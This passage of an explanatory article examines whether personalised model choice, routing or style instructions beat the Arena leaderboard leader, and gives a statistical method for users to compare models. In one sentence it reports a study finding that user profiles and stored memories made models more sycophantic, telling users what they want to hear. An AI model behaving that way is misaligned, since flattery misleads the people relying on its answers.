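Even this is optimistic for a person working alone, because the simulated platform starts with information about how tastes vary across the population and has a full description of every answer the user compared. Someone who just counts which model they voted for most often would learn more slowly, for the same reason that single users' rankings on Arena are noisy.

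The 53% figure is less reliable than it looks. If users differed only in their tastes for style, the best model would differ from Gemini for just 27% of them. If they differed only in their tastes for the three model attributes, the figure would be 47%. Those tastes are mostly about reasoning and context windows, since the estimated differences over benchmark scores are close to zero. But Arena's voters can't see a model's context window, and Caoui points out that most Arena conversations are a single exchange, too short for it to matter. The supposed taste for long context windows probably reflects some other trait that models with long context windows share. Users may really disagree about that trait, but nobody has identified it.

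### Choosing an answer instead of a model

The gains are much larger if a router can compare all ten models' answers to each prompt and pick the one that suits the user best. The answers it picks beat Gemini's 65% of the time, with an average gain of 0.81 logits. A router that picks the best answer for the average user wins only 54% of the time, so most of the benefit comes from tailoring the choice to the user. The personalised router picks Gemini more often than any other model, but for only 29% of answers. The models it picks have an average benchmark score of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini.

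This requires ten answers to every prompt. When the router had to choose a model before seeing any answers, most of the advantage disappeared. It won 50% of the time using only the prompt, no better than always using Gemini, and 54% when it also used 40 of the user's past choices.

One reason is that a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Fradkin and colleagues had nine of the models answer 497 prompts five times each. Across one model's answers to the same prompt, the value to the average user had a standard deviation of 0.56 logits. The models' strengths on individual prompts varied by about as much, 0.54 logits. So if a user compares two models once on a prompt and prefers one answer, chance variation in the answers is about as likely an explanation as a real advantage on that prompt.

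Some of the router's success must therefore come from having many answers to choose from, whichever models wrote them. To test this, the researchers had Gemini answer each prompt ten times and let the router choose among those answers, again knowing the user's tastes. These are the win rates against a single Gemini answer, with the average gain in logits in brackets:

| Answers to choose from | All from Gemini | Each from a different model |
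|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% (0.24) | 55% (0.28) |
| 3 | 57% (0.34) | 58% (0.42) |
| 5 | 58% (0.44) | 61% (0.59) |
| 10 | 61% (0.55) | 65% (0.81) |

Choosing the best of ten Gemini answers provides about two-thirds of the gain from choosing the best answer from ten different models. Choosing the better of two Gemini answers gains 0.24 logits, as much as a user would gain by switching permanently to their own best model if their tastes were known exactly. A user can do this without a router by asking the same question twice and keeping the answer they prefer, although it takes longer and doubles the running cost.

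Some evidence suggests that software can make such choices for real people too. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), a method learned each person's taste from 5 or 10 comparisons, then picked from 20 answers to a question or, in a second test, from 40 images. The improvements seen with simulated users carried over to people.

Caoui also reports that in July 2025 the average user's benefit was 6.35 logits from using the best model for each prompt and 5.21 from staying with one provider. This difference may overstate the loss from loyalty, because the formula would produce a gap even if everyone had the same taste. It gives each model a random bonus on each prompt and assumes that the user always finds the highest total. With three equally good providers, that alone would create a gap of $\ln 3$, or 1.1 logits, which is almost the whole difference.

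### Telling the leading model what the user likes

A user who dislikes the leading model's long answers can ask it for shorter ones. Fradkin and colleagues simulated this with 100 artificial users, turning each user's strongest preferences into up to four instructions, such as to keep the answer short or to leave out links. Gemini answered 100 prompts with each user's instructions, and answered them once with no instructions.

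The answers with instructions won 68% of the time against Gemini's original ones, a gain of 1.0 logits. On the same prompts, the best of ten models' ordinary answers, chosen for each user, won 65% of the time. The instructions suited only the person they were for. Under the average user's tastes, the answers with instructions won 49% of the time against fresh answers without them. Instructions based on only ten past choices gained 0.37 logits, more than permanently switching models gained even with perfect knowledge.

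Instructions can make up for a weaker model. The personalised router hardly ever chose Llama 4 Maverick, but Llama with instructions beat Gemini without them 54% of the time.

However, the simulation is biased towards this remedy, because the same estimated tastes determined both the instructions and the scores. An answer that followed the instructions was almost bound to score well. Links accounted for 42% of the gain, and the scoring counts a link whether or not it works. If links added nothing to the score, instructions would win 61% of the time and the ten-model router 64%.

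Switching models can still help someone who has already tried instructions. When the researchers chose the best of six models for each user and gave that model the instructions, the win rate rose from 68% to 72%. A user could start by asking the leading model for the style they want, and try other models if they still dislike the result.

This advice applies to differences in taste, since instructions about style won't make a model better at tax questions. The simulation also can't show how much a user would lose through expensive mistakes, because Arena's voters lose nothing when an answer is wrong.

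### Do real people prefer personalised answers?

The closest test with real people had a similar result. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), 28 volunteers each saw 30 prompts and chose between two answers to each one. A program learned each volunteer's tastes from the first 15 choices. For the other 15, the volunteers chose between GPT-4o's answer and a version adapted to their tastes, without knowing that anything had changed. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points.

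Other studies have been less encouraging, especially when the model received facts about the person instead of instructions about the answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers to their own past questions, written with and without access to memories drawn from their ChatGPT history and recent life. Their preferences depended on how eagerly the researchers told the model to use the memories:

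| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

Under the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memories to those without by 48% to 37%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memories by 60% to 31%. So the choice of model may matter more once a user has shared personal information. The researchers selected pairs in which the memories made a substantial difference, so the effects would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

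In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) also gave models facts about users that human annotators had judged relevant. Three annotators rated 54.6% of the resulting answers as equal to or worse than generic ones, though they were judging on behalf of other people, who might have disagreed. Language models acting as judges gave the same personalised answers higher scores than the annotators did, so simulated gains from personalisation may be too high. Fradkin and colleagues based their scoring on human votes, which should reduce this problem.

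In PRISM-X, too, the version of Llama that received a description of the participant did worse than the ordinary version. Kirk and colleagues also surveyed the participants, who viewed systems that ask people for their preferences more favourably than systems that infer those preferences from demographics or past chats.

Telling a model too much may also have side effects. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* tested 13 models and found that user profiles and stored memories made them more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear, and made them bring up irrelevant personal details more often. A request for short answers without emoji seems unlikely to cause either problem, though the study does not appear to have tested such requests separately.

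### Lasting tastes or passing moods?

All the simulations assume that a user who likes tables today will like them next month. Fradkin and colleagues couldn't test this because they treated every battle as if it came from a different person. Arena links only some votes to the same voter, mostly within one sitting, and the researchers did not use those links.

They inferred the differences between users from how predictable the votes were. Suppose the more accurate of two answers wins 73% of the time when neither contains a link. If some people love links and others hate them, adding a link to one answer will make some voters ignore the difference in accuracy. With the spread of tastes they estimated for links, the more accurate answer's win rate would fall to about 67%. But the win rate would fall just as much if everyone's feelings about links changed from one request to the next, or if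 some links were useful and others irrelevant.

If only part of the variation lasts, users gain less by switching. Let $d$ be how much a user would gain, in logits, by moving from the common choice A to model B, with a negative number for a loss. Only users with a positive $d$ should switch, so the average gain across all users is

$$E[\max(d, 0)].$$

Suppose B is 0.3 logits worse than A on average, and $d$ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6. Then B is better for 31% of users, and the average gain across all users is 0.12 logits. If half of the variance is only mood, the standard deviation of lasting tastes falls to 0.42, B is better for 24% of users, and the average gain is 0.06 logits. The 53% and 55% from the simulation would also fall, though nobody knows how far.

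People were inconsistent over three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which suggests that some of the variation in preferences is temporary. Asking twice and choosing between the answers, or writing an instruction for a single request, would still work for a user whose preferences change, because both depend only on what the user wants at that moment.

The researchers collected no new votes on these strategies, so every win rate is a prediction from the fitted model. That model ranked the ten language models in roughly the same order as real votes between them did, with a correlation of 0.71. This supports the estimates of what people like on average, but it doesn't show that the fitted model can predict which users should switch.

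### Prices and newer models

A small loss in quality may be worth accepting for a lower price. Fradkin and colleagues left out running costs and waiting time, and they measured gains in logits because Arena's users pay nothing. Caoui offers a rough way to convert logits into money, using survey evidence that language models were worth $98 a month to the average American user in 2024. One logit on Caoui's scale is worth $21 to $29 a month, depending on whether people use one provider or several. At that rate, the 0.24 logits from using one's own best model would be worth about $5 to $7 a month, and the 0.14 from learned tastes about $3 to $4. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, since the two studies' scales differ and someone who relies on a model for work could value it far more.

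People seem willing to accept cheaper models when they can't see the names. In *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026), 51 participants voted on pairs of answers or images. One method used a participant's votes to find the highest-quality model, with scoring like Arena's. The other, CUPID, also considered price and let participants describe what they wanted. In blind ratings, participants judged CUPID's choices to be about as good as the first method's or better, and CUPID's choices cost less. Both methods learned from the participant's own votes, so the study didn't compare CUPID with the public leaderboard.

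The models in the simulation are also well behind today's. In late November, Arena's first and tenth text models were only 26 points apart, or about 0.15 logits. When models are this close on average, even modest differences in taste can change which one is best for a user. If A and B in the example above were equally good on average, B would be better for half of all users and the average gain from switching would double, from 0.12 to 0.24 logits. But the gain would shrink if newer models give more similar answers, or if they follow style instructions so well that users can get what they want from any of them.

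## How can a user check whether their best model differs?

A user can often check whether their best model differs from the leaderboard's by using published scores in a spreadsheet, and needs to run tests only if those scores don't give a clear answer. The most efficient order is to log the requests, estimate how much each kind of mistake matters, pick a few candidates from a leaderboard, reweight their published scores, and then compare the last two or three without knowing which model wrote which answer.

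### Logging the requests

A few weeks of logged requests usually cover the common tasks. In a log of 300 requests, a task that makes up 20% of the work will normally appear as 15% to 25%. A log of that size can miss rare tasks. If one request in 200 concerns a tax deadline, there is about a 22% chance that the log contains none. Mistakes on rare tasks can do much of the harm, so the user should add by hand any they know come up at year end or in an emergency.

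A user should sort the log of their requests into narrow categories. Jung and colleagues asked practitioners to pick out the parts of Arena's data that matched their work, and one found that a broad category seemed relevant but its subcategories were not. A user who sorts everything into "writing" and "coding" can make the same mistake.

Recording what each answer was for also helps. In *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), researchers chose what an AI tool should include in reports on their questions, then chose again five months later. One researcher first asked for definitions in a report on fall detection because they suited its audience, but left them out the second time because the researcher already knew what a fall is. In a log that recorded only the topic, these would look like the same task.

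### Pricing the mistakes

A user can estimate how much they would pay to avoid one mistake on each kind of task. The amount can vary widely between users. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that an error in a hospital's medical notes probably costs more than $100, while an error in an online shop's search costs perhaps $1. Waiting matters much more to the shop, because slow pages drive customers away.

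Users need the average cost of a mistake, but they can easily estimate the cost of a typical one instead. If 99 out of 100 missed contract clauses do no harm and the other costs $20,000, the typical miss costs nothing, but the average is $200. The average is the right figure even for a user who is very unsure of the cost, because a model's expected loss is proportional to the average cost.

A range is enough at this stage because, as Zellinger and Thomson point out, the same model often wins across much of it.

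### Making a shortlist

A user can rule out most models with little effort by using the leaderboard. The shortlist should include the overall leader, the leaders in the categories that matter most to the user, the model they already use and perhaps a cheap one. Taking only the overall top three could miss a specialist, such as MiniMax-M1 in mathematics. The user can then drop any model that another one matches or beats on every relevant task at no higher price.

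Two finalists are much easier to test than eight models, which make 28 pairs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a software package for small tests, and gives the example of a student building an interview-practice app who has 20 test items for 28 comparisons. If each of the 28 comparisons were independent and had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 76%. The software corrects for this, so it will rarely find a winner from so few items.

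*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) recommends comparing every pair when there are three or fewer models. For longer lists, testers often compare each model with one shared reference model instead. This wastes effort, since even the best reference in the study left 39% of the samples as ties. A reference of middling strength works better for a full ranking, because nearly every model loses to a very strong one and beats a very weak one.

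### Finding the break-even weights

Next, the user replaces the leaderboard's weights with their own and looks for the point at which the order changes. Suppose 80% of requests are emails and 20% are contract checks. Model A makes 3 fewer mistakes per 100 emails, and model B makes 4 fewer per 100 contract checks. If $c_e$ and $c_c$ are the costs of a mistake on each, B is better when

$$0.2 \cdot 0.04 \cdot c_c > 0.8 \cdot 0.03 \cdot c_e,$$

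or when a contract mistake costs more than three times as much as an email mistake.

Two calculations show whether the ranking could flip within the plausible range of mistake costs. The first uses the highest cost for every task where A leads and the lowest for every task where B leads, and the second does the reverse. If the same model is better in both, it is better across the whole range, and the user can stop. Suppose an email mistake costs $1 to $5 and a contract mistake costs $10 to $200. A is then better by 4 cents a request at one extreme, and B is better by about $1.58 at the other. The ranking can flip, but wrongly choosing B would lose at most 4 cents a request, compared with about $1.58 for wrongly choosing A, so many users would choose B without further testing.

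The error rates are uncertain too, and treating a published score as exact is probably the most common mistake at this step. The benchmark closest to contract checking may use much shorter contracts or not penalize missing answers. If B's real lead on the user's contracts could be anything from zero to 8 points, the user should test the models on contracts, because more testing on emails would add little.

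### Tools that do the reweighting

Some tools can save the user from sorting requests and matching them to benchmarks. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict every model's Bradley-Terry score on a given prompt. In their example, SQL database queries were only 0.6% of Arena's prompts. A stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so a separate SQL leaderboard would have required around a million Arena votes in total. Their system learns from up to 1.5 million votes on all kinds of prompts and applies what it learns to SQL.

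For a user with $N$ past prompts $z_1, \dots, z_N$, it averages the predicted chances of a win,

$$\bar P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A(z_i)-\theta_B(z_i))}},$$

and then finds the single set of Bradley-Terry scores that best matches these averages. The user doesn't have to vote on anything.

Frick and colleagues tested the system's predictions on 41,507 votes left out of its training data. The system's improvement over the ordinary leaderboard was several times as large as the leaderboard's improvement over a coin toss. In January 2025, they also put the system on Arena as a router that sent each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. One version reached first place with 1,389 points, 25 more than the best single model. This is a modest gain, equivalent to winning about 54% of the time against that model. On LiveBench, a test with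 objectively correct answers, the largest version scored higher than any single model it could choose from.

The personal rankings have had a narrower test. Given 100 to 250 random prompts about mathematics or in Chinese, the system came close to the voters' ranking for that category. This suggests a few weeks of requests are enough for the ranking to reflect a user's mix of tasks. It doesn't show that the ranking fits the user's taste, because two people with the same prompts get the same result. The published system also covers 130 models from early 2025 and before, so someone would have to retrain it on recent votes before it could help a user choose between current models.

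Jung and colleagues built an interface that shows Arena's prompts as a tree of topics and lets the user decide how to weight them. The user ticks the relevant topics, can give some of them double weight, and sees the ranking of models change. Clicking on a result shows the prompts behind it, so the user can leave out prompts that nobody would want to count. For example, more than 1,000 prompts contain only a greeting, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those.

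Ten practitioners, including engineers, a security consultant and a university lecturer, used the tool in 45-minute sessions to choose among ten models for a particular job. One had thought Claude Opus was the best model, but found that Gemini Pro did better on the chosen topics. Another saw that Kimi had won 100% of its battles in a mathematics education category, and rightly ignored the result because it came from so few battles. A third added related topics to get a larger sample. The study shows that people with experience can use the tool sensibly. However, Jung and colleagues did not check whether the participants would have been happier with the models they chose, and the interface can show only which answers Arena's voters preferred.

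A third tool lets the user describe their taste in words. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, collected answers from 12 models to 522 everyday and creative questions. A small judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model and decides which fits the user's stated criteria better. The criteria made a dramatic difference:

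| Model | General ranking | Prefers detailed analysis | Prefers concise answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1st | 1st | 12th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5th | 3rd | 8th |
| GPT-4.1 | 7th | 11th | 4th |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12th | 12th | 1st |

In tests, the judge model matched a criterion to the right answer about 95% of the time. But GPT-4o had written those criteria after reading both answers and guessing why somebody might prefer each one. This is good evidence that the judge can apply a stated criterion, but Jia and colleagues did not compare their rankings with any real user's. Also, nobody had asked the models that wrote the answers to be brief, and a user who wants shorter answers could try asking for them before switching models.

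### Comparing the finalists blind

If the user still can't tell which of the two remaining models is better, they can run both on real requests from the log, with the instructions and effort settings they would use every day. A script or a colleague should hide the models' names and shuffle which answer comes first. Prompts invented for the test tend to be puzzles rather than everyday requests, and prompts the user has spent months adjusting for their current model will favour that model.

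Quick votes can favor longer answers over more useful ones. In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that each extra 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 57% higher odds that people would choose it. A user can guard against this by putting each answer to its intended use, such as editing a drafted email until it is ready to send, and recording how long that takes.

The number of comparisons depends on how lopsided the user's preference is. Let $p$ be the share of votes that the better model would get in the long run. To have an 80% chance of detecting the preference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the user needs about

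$$n = \left( \frac{1.96 \cdot 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5} \right)^2$$

comparisons that don't end in a tie:

| True preference | Comparisons needed | Votes the winner must get |
|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 783 | 420 |
| 60–40 | 194 | 112 |
| 70–30 | 47 | 31 |
| 80–20 | 20 | 15 |

If 30% of comparisons end in ties, finding a 60–40 preference takes about 277 comparisons instead of 194. Comparing three finalists, with a correction for testing three pairs, takes about 260 decisive comparisons per pair.

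These are the usual standards for a scientific claim, and a user who can easily switch models doesn't need to meet them. If the true preference is 60–40, the better model will be ahead after 50 votes about 90% of the time. The user can choose whichever model is ahead, and mistakes will mostly happen when the two are nearly equal and the wrong choice matters little. With only a few votes, it is safer to pull the result towards the leaderboard's, as in the shrinkage formula for Arena's users.

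A user who wants a firm conclusion is better off deciding the number of comparisons in advance. Testing for significance at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

### Marking right and wrong answers

Votes suit questions of taste. When answers can be right or wrong, the user should give both models the same tasks and look at the ones that only one model got right. In the contract example, suppose A alone fails on 7% of contracts, B alone fails on 3%, and both fail on another 7%. A then has an error rate of 14% and B one of 10%. Only one model is right on 10% of the contracts, and in 70% of those cases it is B. This is a 70–30 preference, so the user needs about 47 contracts that only one model gets right, which means testing about 470 in all. If the models were given different contracts, the user would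 need about 1,030 for each model, because one batch might happen to be harder than the other.

The user can save marking time by first running both models on every task and skipping those where they gave the same answer. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) presents Select-LLM, a method for choosing which answers to label in order to find the best model with fewer labels. The paper also measures how many labels it takes to find a nearly best model, which is often all a user needs.

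A model can answer the same request well once and badly the next time, so it might seem sensible to run every task several times. New tasks are usually more informative. If $\sigma_t$ is how much the difference between two models varies from task to task, and $\sigma_r$ is how much it varies from run to run, the average over $n$ tasks with $r$ runs each has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_r^2/r}{n}.$$

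If results vary as much between runs of the same task as between tasks, running 30 tasks three times each cuts the variance by a third compared with running them once, while running 90 different tasks once each cuts it by two-thirds. Repeated runs are worthwhile when the user has no more tasks or needs to know whether a model is consistent. Five runs on each of 30 tasks do not count as 150 separate comparisons.

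### Rare and expensive mistakes

A random sample from the log is a poor way to find rare, expensive errors. Suppose a model misses a ruinous clause in one contract out of 500, at a cost of $10,000. That adds $20 to the average cost of a check, probably far more than everything else the user could measure. In a random sample of 100 contracts, the user would see no such miss 82% of the time. Even if the user finds none in 300 contracts, the miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%, which would add $100 to the average cost of a check.

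The user can test the dangerous cases directly. If the clause appears in 1% of contracts and the model misses it 20% of the time, the user can collect or write 50 contracts that contain it and expect about ten misses. Finding as many in ordinary contracts would take about 5,000 of them. The user then multiplies the miss rate by the share of contracts that contain the clause, because the miss rate alone would overstate the danger by a factor of 100.

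The same reasoning helps a user divide a test between ordinary tasks. If results vary about equally on each task, the user gets the most precise estimate of the difference in cost by testing each task in proportion to its share of requests multiplied by the cost of an error. If an email mistake costs $1 and a contract mistake costs $200, about 98% of the test cases should be contracts.

### Can a model vote in the user's place?

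Reading several hundred pairs of answers is tedious, but a language model can do it in minutes. Recent evidence suggests that models can apply a standard the user has written down, but are much worse at guessing what a particular person will prefer.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tried to imitate 32 trained raters, who had compared pairs of answers and could call a pair neutral. The set-up it recommends showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight of a rater's earlier verdicts and the rater's spoken reasons. The model correctly predicted 58% of that person's other verdicts on harmlessness and 56% on helpfulness, compared with 48% and 50% without examples. The reasons helped most, while records of what raters had clicked on often made predictions worse. Using more than four examples added little.

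But the method did not reliably beat a rule that always guesses the rater's own most common verdict. When a rater disagreed with the majority, the method was right only 36% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess among three options. These cases matter most to someone who suspects the leaderboard doesn't suit them. He and colleagues did not ask the raters to judge the same pairs again, so it isn't clear how much better any method could have done. Simulated users in PRISM-X were also poor at naming a participant's favourite.

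Balepur and colleagues measured how consistent people are. They also had GPT-5 predict which suggestions a researcher would accept for a report, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.50. It scored 0.61 with examples from all the researchers, 0.68 with that researcher's own history, and 0.60 with five rules the researcher had written about their ideal tool. When the researchers chose again after five months, their new choices predicted their old ones with a score of 0.67. GPT-5 scored 0.66 on the same questions, so on average it predicted the researchers' choices about as well as they did themselves. It was much less reliable for the two most consistent researchers, whose preferences should have been the easiest to learn.

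For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of good answers in which one met a user's personal criteria and the other avoided them. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right one 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. It hadn't seen the user's profile or criteria, so it must have relied on what people generally like. Jia and colleagues' judge did far better because each test came with a criterion written for that pair of answers. General rules such as those in *DRACULA* often don't settle a particular case.

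If a judge is right 75% of the time and its errors are random, it will turn the user's 60–40 preference into 55–45, and the test will need 783 comparisons instead of 194. Systematic errors are worse, because more comparisons won't remove them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour their own writing and that the order of the answers can affect their choices. It also warns that a judge can be highly consistent without agreeing with people.

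A user who wants to try a judge model anyway should first vote on about 100 pairs themselves and check how often its choices match theirs. The judge should come from a different company than the finalists and be given each pair in both orders. It may be accurate enough to replace most of the user's marking when the task is checking contracts against a list of required clauses, but probably not when the task is deciding which of two emails sounds more like the user.

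### When to stop

The check is worth doing only if it could save more than it costs. In the drafting, code and tax example, the right model saved $0.655 per task, or about $330 a month at 500 tasks a month. If testing took 12 hours at $40 an hour, and moving prompts and software to the new model cost another $500, the user would recover the total of $980 in three months. At 50 tasks a month, that would take two and a half years, and both models would be obsolete long before then.

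The user can make a similar estimate before starting a test. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the challenger is better, that it would save $0.10 a request if so, and that the user makes 500 requests a month and expects to keep the model for six months. Even a perfect test would be worth only

$$0.3 \times \$0.10 \times 500 \times 6 = \$90.$$

That might justify an afternoon of blind comparisons, but not marking 470 contracts. When the remaining models are this close, the user may as well choose the cheaper or faster one, and repeat the reweighting when a new model appears or their work changes.
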